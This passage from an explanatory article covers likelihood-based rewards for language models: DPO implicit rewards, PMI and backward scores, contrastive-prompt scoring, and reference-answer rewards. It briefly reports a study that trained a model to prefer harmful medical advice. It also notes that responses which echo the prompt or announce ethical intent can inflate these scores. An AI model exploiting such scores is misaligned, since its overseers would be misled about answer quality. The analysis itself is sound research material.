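| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 53% | 99% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 54% | 93% | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 53% | 99% | 97% |

Raw likelihood agreed with the judges less than half the time. Length probably explains much of this, since judges usually choose the longer answer and longer answers have lower total likelihoods. Dividing by length raised the models' agreement to just above 50%. For comparison, GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with no preference training, scored 40% on raw likelihood and 50% after dividing by length.

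Most tuned models also stayed below 60% accuracy on other common datasets. One exception was a set of synthetic instructions, where several models ranked about 94% of pairs correctly by length-normalised likelihood. The untuned Llama 2 scored 93.6% there and its chat version 94.5%, so preference training contributed little to the high accuracy.

The idealised figures come from a theorem about the best possible model. If a share α of raters prefer the chosen response, then

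π*(y_w | x) / π*(y_l | x) = [π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] × [α / (1 − α)]^(1/β).

This follows from the formula for π*. Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for the other cancels Z and leaves the reference ratio times exp((r_w − r_l)/β). Under the Bradley-Terry model, exp(r_w − r_l) equals α / (1 − α).

In the table above, answer 1's log-probability under the reference model is 8 lower than answer 2's. If 80% of raters prefer answer 1, the log-ratio of answer 1 to answer 2 under the best model is −8 + log(4)/β. With β = 0.1 this is −8 + 13.9 = 5.9, so answer 1 becomes more probable. With β = 1 it is −8 + 1.4 = −6.6, so answer 2 remains more probable. The order changes at a β of about 0.17. In both cases, the implicit reward is 1.39 higher for answer 1, which matches the 80% preference. A perfectly trained model can therefore have perfect reward accuracy and still rank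 many pairs wrongly by likelihood.

The idealised accuracy depends on β, which developers don't always disclose, so Chen and colleagues tried five values from 0.01 to 10. The table shows the medians, which look too high for raw likelihoods. At the middle value, β = 1, a three-to-one vote adds only 1.1 to the log-ratio. Even a unanimous vote adds only about 6.9, because the calculation replaces the dissenters' zero share with 0.001. A chosen answer with 40 extra tokens, each with a log-probability of −0.5, starts 20 below the rejected answer. Many such pairs would probably stay in the wrong order, so the gap between real and ideal models may be smaller than the table suggests. The measured accuracies of 40% to 54% don't depend on this calculation.

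### Why training rarely changes the order

Chen and colleagues also ran DPO themselves, on GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, with human preferences about helpfulness. The loss fell steadily, but when validation loss was lowest, fewer than 10% of the pairs that began in the wrong order had switched to the right one. Most of the drop in loss came from widening the margin on pairs already in the right order.

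A second theorem helps explain this. Let c be the reference model's lead for the rejected response. The trained model ranks the pair correctly only once the loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc). In our example c is 8, so with β = 0.1 the loss must fall from 0.69 to 0.37. The training in the table only reduced it to 0.55. With β = 1, the loss would have to fall to about 0.0003.

Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, describe the same difficulty in terms of a margin. They rewrite the DPO loss as

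−log σ( β [log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)] − γ ), with γ = β [log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x)].

The loss is low when the trained model's lead for the chosen response, multiplied by β, is well above γ. For answer 1 in our example, γ is −0.8, so the loss can become fairly low while answer 1 is still behind the rejected response. When the reference model already puts the chosen response ahead, γ is positive, and the trained model needs a larger lead for the loss to be low.

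The size of each update is proportional to 1 minus the σ term. This factor is 0.5 for every pair at the start of training, whether or not the pair is in the right order, and it has dropped to 0.31 by the time answer 1 becomes as probable as answer 2. Deng and colleagues replace γ with a margin that is large for wrongly ranked pairs and zero for correctly ranked ones, and they report better likelihood ranking accuracy, their main measure.

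It is less clear whether more accurate likelihood rankings make a better chatbot. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues followed a Pythia model through DPO training and had GPT-4 compare its answers with a baseline. At first, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the model moved further from its reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The researchers suspect that too much emphasis on the margin damages abilities the model acquired in pretraining.

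They still consider likelihood ranking accuracy more important in practice than reward accuracy, because chatbots generate text from the trained model and not from the ratio. That is reasonable for writing answers, but reward accuracy is the relevant measure for ranking existing ones. A model with a likelihood ranking accuracy of 42% may still provide a useful implicit reward.

### What newer measurements add

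Preference training can change likelihood rankings much more. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (October 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 pairs to prefer harmful advice, then tested it on new pairs. Before training, the harmful medical answer had the higher length-normalised likelihood in 16% of pairs. After DPO on medical pairs, it did in 69%, so more than half of the pairs must have changed order. A reward model trained on the same pairs preferred the harmful answer 99% of the time.

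This makes it less likely that the figure of under 10% holds generally. Length normalisation may be part of the reason, because it shrinks the initial gaps that training has to overcome. The result also varied with the model. For Qwen3-8B, the harmful answer was more likely in at most 49% of pairs, in every domain and with every training method used.

*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) extends the theory to rankings of several answers. Under its conditions, the best model's implicit rewards never reverse the true order, but its likelihoods are guaranteed to follow that order only if β is small enough. For two neighbouring answers in the ranking, β must be no larger than the better answer's lead in implicit reward divided by the worse answer's lead in log-likelihood under the reference model. In our example this limit is 1.39/8, or about 0.17,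 the same turning point as before. If the reference model already ranks the answers correctly, any β works.

### Leaving out the reference model

Scoring with a ratio requires running two models, and some developers don't say which reference model they used. A common workaround is to leave out the reference model. *Reward Auditor*, for instance, sets the reference probability to 1 for every answer when the reference model is unavailable. The score is then the trained model's log-likelihood times β, so it has all the problems of raw likelihood.

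*RM-Bench* (2024) measured how much accuracy drops without the reference model, using four DPO models that share the same reference model but were trained on different preference datasets. Their accuracies were 62.1%, 59.9%, 58.8% and 57.5% with the reference model, and 54.4%, 53.6%, 44.6% and 47.8% without it. These drops of 6 to 14 percentage points left two of the models below chance. *RewardBench* (2024) also found clear losses in accuracy across ten DPO models.

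Leaving out the reference model during training too avoids this. *SimPO* (2024) replaces the ratio in the DPO loss with the average log-likelihood per token, and the version that Deng and colleagues describe also requires the chosen response's average to exceed the rejected one's by a fixed margin. The training reward is then close to the likelihood the model uses to generate text, whereas DPO trains on a ratio that isn't used in generation.

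*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) used log-ratios to grade the individual steps of a solution and then picked the best of several solutions. Unlike on the two benchmarks, removing the reference model from both training and scoring did not consistently hurt the results. The suggested explanation is that the reference model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, already gave good steps higher probabilities than bad ones, so subtracting its log-probabilities removes useful information along with the effect of clichés. The reference model is therefore most worth keeping when its ranking is poor, or when training relied on it and its preferences differ from those of the judges.

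### Any two models define a reward

The formula for the implicit reward applies to any two models, even if different companies built them separately. For models π₁ and π₂, the reward is r = β log [π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)]. If π₁ is the reference model, the factor exp(r/β) is π₂/π₁, so the best model under this reward is exactly π₂, provided that π₁ gives some probability to every answer π₂ can write. We can then treat π₂ as if someone had trained it from π₁ with that reward.

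In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used this ratio to compare Meta's Llama models with Google's Gemma models. They scored every token shared by both vocabularies as a possible answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

The raw difference in log-probabilities, or log-ratio, turned out to be a poor score for this purpose. A meaningless token with a probability of 10⁻¹² under one model and 10⁻⁸ under the other has a log-ratio of 9.2, although neither model would ever write it. A sensible word with probabilities of 5% and 30% has a log-ratio of only 1.8. Ranking the whole vocabulary by log-ratio can therefore put meaningless tokens at both ends.

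Their solution is to multiply the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which they call mixture weighting:

½ (π₁ + π₂) × (log π₂ − log π₁).

The sensible word now scores 0.31 and the junk token about 0.00000005. Swapping the two models flips the sign of each score, which reverses the ranking but leaves the magnitudes unchanged.

To check the method, Christian and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma to answer such questions with one of ten words about authority, including "obedience" and "duty". They then tested which of eight scores could find these words by comparing the copy with the original. When the prompts had the same format as in training, mixture weighting and three other scores ranked all ten words in the top ten, but the raw log-ratio did not. With a different format, mixture weighting tied for best with a score that weights by the second model's probability alone.

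The weighted score differs from the reward in the derivation because it gives more weight to differences in answers the models are likely to write. A probable answer with a small log-ratio can therefore outrank an improbable one with a large log-ratio. This works well for single words. For whole paragraphs, the weights would bring back the preference for short answers, because longer answers have far smaller probabilities.

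When Christian and colleagues compared Llama 3.2 3B with Gemma 2 2B, the highest-scoring of 85,517 tokens was "Freedom". The lowest was a formatting mark for bold text, and "Love" was second lowest. They repeated the comparison for 21 pairs of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21, and "Love" was always among the two lowest tokens. The gap also tended to grow with model size. These results show that the difference isn't limited to one small model, but the pairs aren't 21 independent tests, since the same few models appear repeatedly and come from only two families.

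### Whose preferences does the ratio reflect?

For a model that has reached the optimum, we can rearrange the earlier formula into

log π*(y | x) = log π_ref(y | x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x).

The first term reflects the text that the reference model learned from, and the second reflects the judges' preferences. In the example with β = 0.1, the first term contributes −8 to answer 1's lead and the second contributes 13.9. A plain likelihood combines both terms, while the ratio between a model and its own reference keeps only the second. The ratio between Llama and Gemma doesn't isolate such a term, because it includes every difference between the two models, from their pretraining data to how often they use bold text.

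Chen and colleagues note that crowdworkers chose the preferred answers in one of their datasets, Reddit votes determined them in another, and GPT-4 chose them in a third. An implicit reward learned from the third dataset partly imitates GPT-4's preferences.

Even human preferences don't show how people write. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) trained models on responses to prompts and gave more weight to the responses that people preferred. Compared with equal weights, this widened the likelihood margin between preferred and rejected responses, but it made new human-written responses less probable in all four settings. Randomly reassigning the same unequal weights lowered the probability of human text at least as much. The drop therefore seems to come from concentrating weight on fewer responses, and may not be due to human preferences themselves.

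Subtracting the reference model's log-likelihood also can't remove all the effects of pretraining, because the reference model's internal representations influence what the trained model learns from the judges. Scalar-head reward models have this problem too. Christian and colleagues examined ten leading ones and found that those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively higher, while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. The same differences appeared in the log-probabilities of the underlying language models, including versions that had only been pretrained.

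To rule out differences in preference data, they trained scalar-head models from Llama and Gemma on the same roughly 77,000 pairs, with the same settings. The gap between the Llama and Gemma models narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In runs with a second dataset, they needed about 100,000 pairs to reduce the gap. A reward model built on Qwen still differed from the Llama and Gemma ones after that much training.

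These biases can then enter the preference data of the next model. Haldar and colleagues used a reward model built on Llama 3.1 to rank the answers that their models learned from. Christian and colleagues had found the preference for achievement words in an earlier reward model from the same developer, also built on Llama 3.1. If the newer reward model has the same preference, an implicit reward learned from its rankings would partly reflect Llama's pretraining, even when the trained model and its reference are both Gemma.

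## The same answer's probability under two different prompts

We can score an answer twice with the same model, changing only the prompt, and subtract one log-likelihood from the other. The difference is the log of the ratio of the two probabilities. Computing it requires no training or reference model, but what it measures depends heavily on the two prompts.

### Subtracting the probability without the question

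The simplest change is to remove the prompt. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, is

PMI(x, y) = log P(y | x) − log P(y),

so it measures how much the prompt x raises the probability of the answer y. Holtzman, West and colleagues use it to correct for the competition between wordings described earlier. One of their test questions asks what a man should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option is "Whirlpool bath", a phrase so rare that a plain likelihood can rank it below "Cup". PMI corrects for the rarity, because the phrase is even less likely without the question.

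log P(y) is hard to estimate well because language models rarely learn from answers with nothing before them. Holtzman and colleagues found that these estimates varied wildly, so they replaced the empty prompt with a short generic one, such as "because" for questions about causes.

On 16 multiple-choice test sets, this version of PMI gave the best or joint best accuracy on 62.5% to 87% of the sets, depending on the model. It raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33% to 58% on a set of science questions. On HellaSwag, where the model must choose the right ending for a passage, PMI reached only 54%, compared with 77% for the length-normalised log-likelihood. Many of the wrong endings in HellaSwag fit the topic but are strange in themselves, and PMI subtracts the part of the log-likelihood that reflects this strangeness. For the same reason, PMI could fail to penalise clumsy writing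 in chatbot answers.

### Predicting the prompt from the answer

We can also turn the question around and compute the backward score, log P(x | y), which is the log-probability of the prompt given the answer. Bayes' rule says that P(x | y) = P(y | x) × P(x) / P(y), so

log P(x | y) = PMI(x, y) + log P(x).

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so the backward score and PMI rank those answers identically if all the probabilities come from a single joint distribution over prompt-answer pairs.

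Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the joint distribution is:

| | "Canberra" | "Sydney" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "What is the capital of Australia?" | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| All other questions | 0.02 | 0.78 |

Given the question about the capital, "Sydney" has a probability of 60% and "Canberra" 40%, so ranking by plain likelihood puts the wrong city first. But "Sydney" is the answer to 90% of all questions and "Canberra" to only 10%. The PMI is log(0.4/0.1) = 1.39 for "Canberra" and log(0.6/0.9) = −0.41 for "Sydney". The question has a probability of 80% given "Canberra" and 13% given "Sydney", with logarithms of −0.22 and −2.01. "Canberra" scores 1.79 higher by either measure.

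The backward score also avoids the competition between wordings, because it measures the probability of the same text (the prompt) for every answer. Holtzman and colleagues tested this on COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects. They turned "The bar closed because it was 3 AM" into "It was 3 AM so the bar closed" and scored the part about the bar. In the original order, "it was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, although the two explanations are equally good. After the flip, the text about the bar had a log-probability of about −12 with either time.

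The effect on accuracy was less clear. Compared with the plain likelihood, flipping the questions raised accuracy for four of the eight models and lowered it slightly for three, including the largest, which fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. That model reached 89.2% with PMI in the original order. By Bayes' rule, PMI and the backward score should agree, but "so" and "because" aren't exact opposites, and the flipped sentences often sound less natural.

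### Why the two directions disagree

To compute a backward score, an ordinary language model has to process the answer first and then predict the prompt. Reversing the order produces a different text, and next-token training doesn't force the probabilities of the two texts to obey Bayes' rule. A model may also have learned a fact in only one direction. It might complete "Paulina Rubio's parent is" correctly but fail on "Susana Dosamantes's child is", which is called the reversal curse.

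Seo and Lim (2026) measured this disagreement in *Distilling Directional Verification*. They gave four language models the name of a parent and a list of candidate children, then averaged the models' scores. Ranking the children by the log-likelihood of their names, averaged over tokens, put a correct child first for 53.6% of parents. Using totals instead of averages, and subtracting each name's log-probability without the parent, raised this to 75.2%. Ranking by the backward score, which is the probability of the parent's name after the child's, reached 90.7%. If the last two scores came from one joint distribution, their results should have been almost the same.

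That test favoured the backward score, because Seo and Lim had kept only facts that a model could already recognise in the child-to-parent direction. They ran a second test without this filter, using randomly drawn names as the wrong options. The backward score still did better, at 87.9% against 74.6% for the best corrected forward score. But neither direction is better in general. The advantage reversed for facts in which the parent was the famous one, probably because texts about a famous person tend to name that person first and the relatives later.

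Another approach is to train a model that predicts text from right to left. In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained such models with up to 7 billion parameters, and trained forward models of the same design on the same data for comparison. By the chain rule, ideal forward and reverse models would describe the same joint distribution. In practice, the reverse models fit the text less well, and the larger one answered 39% of a set of trivia questions correctly, against 57% for the matching forward model. Yin and colleagues suggest that earlier text is more informative about each token than later text. That can't be true on average over whole texts, because the total uncertainty is the same in both directions. The reverse direction may be harder to learn.

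Combining forward and backward scores can help if their errors differ. Yin and colleagues used both to choose among solutions to mathematics problems, and reported gains of up to 6.6 percentage points on the AIME 2024 competition and 15 on AMC 2023. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the first gain is two more correct answers. *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs* (2024) had already used time-reversed models to pick the best of several responses without preference data.

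Bayes' rule also tells us what a combination of the two scores does. With a weight of λ on the backward score and 1 − λ on the forward one, a single joint distribution would give

(1 − λ) log P(y | x) + λ log P(x | y) = log P(y | x) − λ log P(y) + a constant for the prompt.

The combination therefore subtracts only part of the answer's own log-probability. It equals the plain likelihood when λ = 0 and PMI when λ = 1. *Pragmatic Reasoning improves LLM Code Generation* (2025) compares its method with CoderReviewer, which chooses between programs by adding the log-probability of the program given the instruction to that of the instruction given the program. This sum ranks programs in the same way as λ = ½.

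### Scoring an image by its prompt

The backward score is especially convenient for images. Many image generators don't provide an easy way to compute the probability of a finished picture, but a language model that accepts images can compute the probability of a text given the picture. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Read It Back*, use this as a reward called SpectraReward. They show a generated image to such a model, without further training, and take the average log-probability of the tokens in the original prompt:

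R(x, image) = average over t of log P(x_t | x₁, …, x_t₋₁, image).

A prompt full of common words gets a higher value whatever the image shows. Subtracting log P(x) would correct for this, but it's unnecessary here because the training method compares 16 images for the same prompt, and the correction would be the same for all of them. Huang and colleagues also checked which tokens become less probable when the image is wrong. When the prompt was for two cats and the image contained five, the drop was mainly in the probability of "Two". When they replaced a guitar with a chair, the probability of "guitar" fell sharply.

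They then trained the image generator BAGEL with three rewards from a language model. GenEval checks objects, counts, colours and positions, and TIIF-Bench tests how well images follow more detailed instructions.

| Reward used in training | GenEval | TIIF-Bench, short prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.0 | 75.2 |
| A rating from 1 to 5 | 77.7 | 67.5 |
| The probability of "yes" when asked if the image shows the prompt | 83.1 | 77.4 |
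| The probability of the prompt | 89.5 | 85.1 |

For the scores in the last row, the part of BAGEL that interprets images judged the pictures BAGEL generated. The images also improved on TIIF-Bench, which was graded by a different model, GPT-4.1, so the improvement doesn't rest only on BAGEL's judgment of its own work. Larger judges weren't always better. With Qwen3-VL judges of 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters, GenEval scores were 87.8, 88.3 and 86.8. Huang and colleagues suspect that a judge works best when it was trained on the same kind of images as the generator.

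*PromptEcho* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) had published nearly the same reward three months earlier, with the instruction "Describe this image in detail." placed before the prompt. A model trained with this reward beat the original generator in 61.5% of comparisons and lost in 34.7%. When the reward was instead a score written out by the same judge, the trained model won 28.0% and lost 31.3%. The written scores were often identical for all images generated from a prompt, which left nothing to learn from. Such ties may also explain the poor results of the 1-to-5 rating in the table, but not those of the "yes" probability, which can take any value between 0 and 1.

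SpectraReward covers only what the prompt states. In an example from Huang and colleagues, "hot coffee" suggests steam to a person, but missing steam may hardly affect the probability of those two words. The reward also doesn't directly measure beauty or safety.

### One good prompt and one bad prompt

To score a quality such as harmlessness, we can keep the user's question in both prompts and add opposite instructions. One prompt tells the model to behave well and the other tells it to behave badly. The contrastive score of an answer is

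s(y) = log P(y | good, x) − log P(y | bad, x).

Imagine that someone secretly picks one of the two instructions, has the model write an answer, and shows us only the question and the answer. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the good instruction was the one used:

P(good | x, y) / P(bad | x, y) = [P(y | good, x) / P(y | bad, x)] × [P(good | x) / P(bad | x)].

The log-odds are s(y) plus a constant that depends on how often the person picks each instruction. If the person picks each equally often, the constant is zero and s(y) equals the log-odds.

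Suppose a user asks how to remove a wasp nest. A careful answer has a log-likelihood of −40 under the good instruction and −46 under the bad one. A reckless answer has −30 and −29. Subtracting the second number from the first gives scores of 6 and −1. If the person chose the instruction by flipping a fair coin, the careful answer has a 99.8% chance of coming from the good instruction and the reckless one has a 27% chance. The log-likelihood under the good instruction alone would have ranked the reckless answer higher, by 10. If the person picked the good instruction only one time in ten, both log-odds would be 2.2 lower, but the ranking by score would be the same.

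This interpretation assumes that the model wrote the answer under one of these two instructions. If a person or another model wrote it, s(y) can still be computed, but it no longer gives the odds that one instruction rather than the other produced the answer. Using s(y) as a reward also assumes that the features that distinguish the two sets of answers are the ones people care about.

Cai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt*, distinguish this contrastive scoring from asking a model for a grade. They argue that a weak model may be bad at putting a judgement into words, but its probabilities still change with the instructions in subtle and informative ways.

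### Direct Large Model Alignment

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, built a training method on this score. Their model writes one answer under each instruction. For harmlessness, the good instruction asks for a "law-abiding, ethical, inoffensive response" and the bad one for an "illegal, unethical, toxic response". The method then compares the two answers with

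R = log [P(a₁ | good, q) / P(a₁ | bad, q)] − log [P(a₂ | good, q) / P(a₂ | bad, q)],

where q is the question, a₁ is the answer written under the good instruction and a₂ is the other one. Finally, it trains the model with DPO, modified so that pairs with a larger R need a larger lead in implicit reward.

Liu and colleagues justify the formula with a hypothesis about single tokens. They assume that suitable instructions exist for which the chance that a token improves the answer equals

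P(token | good) / [P(token | good) + P(token | bad)].

If the Bradley-Terry model describes that chance, a token's log-ratio is how much the token raises the reward. Adding up the log-ratios of all the tokens gives the reward of the whole answer minus a term that depends only on the question, which cancels when we compare two answers to the same question.

If a fair coin flip decides which instruction generates a token, the assumed expression is also the probability that the token came from the good instruction. The hypothesis therefore treats tokens typical of the good instruction as tokens that improve the answer. That seems reasonable in the paper's example, where "not" follows "That is" in a reply to someone who hates their teacher. But "Unfortunately" may also be more common under the good instruction, because polite refusals often start with it, even though it doesn't make an answer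 safer.

To test the score, Liu and colleagues compared it with asking a model in words which answer was better. They judged both methods against GPT-4's choices, using answers from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF and pairs that Llama 2 had written under the two instructions.

| Judge | Method | Dataset answers | Self-written answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | Text | 51.8% | 55.5% |
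| Llama 2 7B | Probability | 53.8% | 77.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | Text | 55.6% | 56.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | Probability | 54.4% | 81.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | Text | 64.8% | 64.9% |

On its own answers, the 7-billion-parameter model did much better using probabilities than a model ten times its size did judging in words. On answers from the dataset, it did little better than guessing, as we would expect from the Bayesian argument. The high figures may partly reflect how Liu and colleagues made the pairs, since a score that detects which instruction produced an answer will usually pick the safer answer. But GPT-4's preferences also followed the score when both answers came from the same instruction, so the score must capture more than which instruction was used.

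GPT-4 compared the trained 7-billion-parameter model with several others on PKU-SafeRLHF questions. The trained model won 55% of comparisons with the untrained model and lost 8%, with the rest tied. It won 40% and lost 38% against a model trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, won 30% and lost 17% against a version trained without the score, and won 53% and lost 24% against one trained on pairs written under a single shared instruction. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from writing the answers under opposite instructions, and the score adds a smaller improvement.

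These experiments used models from 2023, and larger models may benefit less from avoiding verbal judgements. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 was already clearly better at making such judgements than the smaller models.

### Echoes and wording

An answer can get a high backward score by repeating the prompt. Suppose the question about Australia's capital has a log-probability of −20 after the answer "Canberra." and −8 after "The capital of Australia is Sydney." The wrong answer's backward score is then higher by 12. A coherent joint distribution could produce the same ranking, because most texts that contain the longer sentence may well be answers to this question, whether or not the city is right. PMI would also rank the wrong answer higher. Seo and Lim's test avoids this problem because every candidate is just a name. For images, the equivalent would be a picture of the prompt's words.

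Contrastive scores can be gamed in a similar way. A reply that announces its commitment to ethical, law-abiding behaviour is much more probable under the good instruction than the bad one, even if the advice that follows is terrible. Putting the same announcement in front of both answers would remove much of its effect on the comparison, but freely written answers don't share an opening like this.

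The wording of the prompts also matters. Holtzman and colleagues tried 15 wordings of a test that asks whether film reviews are positive. The largest GPT-3 model averaged 74.8% accuracy with PMI and 72.5% with the plain likelihood, but the standard deviations across wordings were 14.0 and 15.7 points, so the choice of wording could easily matter more than the choice of score.

Some methods are less sensitive to the prompt's wording. Liu, Bai and colleagues report similar results with a much longer pair of instructions about harmlessness. Huang and colleagues found that adding an instruction to describe the image changed the values of SpectraReward but had little effect on how it ranked images for the same prompt. They used the instruction only with the InternVL3.5 judges, whose rewards were more stable with it. For *PromptEcho*, Liu, He and colleagues instead wrote their training prompts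 with the same model and instruction that they later used for scoring, so that the judge would predict text in its own style.

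## How probable a response makes a known good answer

The backward score ranks answers by how probable they make the prompt. If the data contain a reference answer (a known good answer stored with the question), we can instead measure how probable a response makes that answer. Researchers use this score mostly to train models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

The standard reward for such training comes from a verifier, usually a program that compares the model's final answer with the reference answer and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Verifiers make many mistakes, even in mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) cites an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics verifiers accepted between 54% and 95% of rewritten answers mathematically identical to the reference. On general science questions, rule-based verifiers recognised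 only 35% to 58% of correct answers. It is hard to see what such a program could check in an essay.

### Scoring the reasoning

Given a prompt x, the model writes some reasoning z and then a final answer. The training program replaces that answer with the reference answer a* and runs the model once over the resulting text. The reward combines the probabilities p₁ to p_T that the model gives to the T tokens of a*.

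The reward therefore ranks the model's reasoning, regardless of the final answer the model wrote. Suppose the model makes two attempts at the question about Australia's capital. In one, it writes that parliament sits in Canberra, and the stored answer "Canberra" then has a probability of 0.9. In the other, it writes that capitals are usually the largest city, and "Canberra" has a probability of 0.1. The first attempt gets the higher reward even if the model then happened to write "Sydney" as its final answer.

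This procedure doesn't check the reasoning steps, so a lucky guess can make the reference answer as probable as a careful argument does. But the reference answer brings in information from outside the model, which a reward based only on the model's confidence cannot do.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* that replacing the model's answer with the known good one takes some care. Their model marks its answer with a tag that ends in a bracket, and a tokenizer may merge this bracket with the surrounding text differently for different answers. They therefore end the reasoning just before the bracket. Training became unstable when they cut after it instead.

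### Why the plain probability works like an exact-match check

The method of Zhou and colleagues, VeriFree, uses the probability of the whole reference answer:

R = P(a* | x, z) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T.

This is the average score that the reasoning would earn from an exact-match check. Suppose the model samples an answer y after the reasoning, and a verifier pays 1 if y is identical to a* and 0 otherwise. Averaging over every answer the model could write gives

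sum over y of P(y | x, z) × (1 if y = a*, otherwise 0) = P(a* | x, z),

because every term except the one for a* is zero.

After the good reasoning about Canberra, the verifier would give a reward of 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise, while VeriFree would always give 0.9. The average reward is the same, but VeriFree avoids the randomness of sampling an answer, and Zhou and colleagues prove that its training updates vary no more than those from sampled answers.

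Each update changes the probability of the reasoning according to the reward and makes the reference answer more probable after that reasoning. VeriFree multiplies the second change by the reference answer's probability, while a log-probability reward gives it a fixed weight of 1. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the fixed weight can do harm. If the reasoning arrives at 7 apples and the correct answer is 6, the log-probability reward trains the model to write "6" after an argument for 7. VeriFree does this only weakly, because "6" is improbable after that reasoning.

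They trained on about 61,000 questions with reference answers of fewer than seven tokens. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects, rose from 59.8% to 67.2%. Training with a separate verifier model instead raised it to 65.9%.

### Long answers and vanishing probabilities

The following example shows why only very short answers are used. Suppose a reference answer has 200 tokens, and better reasoning raises the probability the model gives each token from 0.35 to 0.36. The table shows the effect on four possible rewards.

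| Reward | Formula | Every token at 0.35 | Every token at 0.36 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | p₁ × … × p_T | 6.5 × 10⁻⁹² | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸⁹ |
| Average token probability | (p₁ + … + p_T) / T | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Log-probability | log p₁ + … + log p_T | −210.0 | −204.3 |
| Average log-probability | (log p₁ + … + log p_T) / T | −1.050 | −1.022 |

The reference answer has become about 280 times as probable, but the probability reward went from roughly 10⁻⁹¹ to roughly 10⁻⁸⁹, and both are zero for any practical purpose. The log-probability rose by 5.6, which is plenty to learn from. (Some training algorithms divide the rewards for a prompt by their standard deviation, which might seem to rescue the probability reward. But they also add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, and this constant is enormous compared with 10⁻⁸⁹.)

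For a single prompt, the probability, the log-probability and the average log-probability rank reasoning attempts in the same order. Every attempt is scored against the same reference answer, so its length T is fixed and dividing by T can't change the ranking as it did when we compared answers of different lengths. The three rewards differ in the margins between attempts, which matter for reinforcement learning. Dividing by T also reduces the influence of prompts with long reference answers.

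Averaging the token probabilities can rank responses differently from multiplying them. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the average because a product depends heavily on its smallest factor. In the paper's example, three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05, perhaps because the model becomes slightly more likely to use a synonym, multiplies the product by five but only raises the average from 0.54 to 0.55.

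The same insensitivity can hide a real mistake. Take the reference answer "The capital city of Australia is Canberra", and suppose the first six tokens each have probability 0.95 whatever the reasoning. If good reasoning gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and bad reasoning gives it 0.01, the average token probabilities are 0.94 and 0.82, while the products are 0.66 and 0.007. Averaging still gives the bad reasoning most of the reward because the rest of the sentence is easy to predict.

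The average worked much better as a reward than the likelihood of the whole sequence. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 questions outside mathematics, without VeriFree's limit on answer length. On TheoremQA, a set of problems that require scientific theorems, the model scored 55.4% when trained with the average and 33.5% when trained with the whole-sequence likelihood.

They also subtracted the score that the reference answer gets without any reasoning, and set negative results to zero. As with pointwise mutual information, the difference measures how much the reasoning helps. The subtracted amount is the same for every attempt at a question, so it should cancel when those attempts are compared. The gain of 2.7 percentage points on TheoremQA therefore probably comes from setting negative results to zero, which gives the same reward to every attempt that does worse than no reasoning.

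To test the ranking directly, Yu and colleagues had people mark eight responses to each of 100 questions as correct or incorrect. They then calculated the chance that a correct response scores above an incorrect one, counting ties as half. On general questions this was 0.61 for a rule-based verifier and 0.69 for a trained verifier model, while Gupta and Joshi reported about 0.90 for the average token probability. In mathematics all three methods scored above 0.9. Part of the gap on general questions comes from the measure, since a verifier that rejects a correct answer gives it the same score as all the incorrect ones and so can't rank it above them. The token probability result is still strong for a score that needs no training, and even a model with 0.5 billion parameters beat the trained verifier.

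The comparison between methods is less settled. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with VeriFree, and it averaged 49.4% over seven benchmarks, compared with 52.0% when trained with a verifier and 53.6% when trained with their own method. Zhou and colleagues had found that VeriFree did slightly better than training with a verifier, but they used newer models and different tests. Gupta and Joshi note that papers also use different graders for final answers, so the same method gets different scores.

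### Rewarding a group of attempts

A model's overall chance of giving the reference answer is the average of P(a* | x, z) over all the reasoning it might write. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, set out to raise the logarithm of this chance. Averaging the log-probabilities of separate attempts gives too low a value, because the average of several logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). Their method, JEPO, samples G pieces of reasoning and computes

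R = log [ (P(a* | x, z₁) + … + P(a* | x, z_G)) / G ].

As G grows, this approaches the value they want. Each attempt then gets credit for the difference between R and the same quantity calculated without that attempt.

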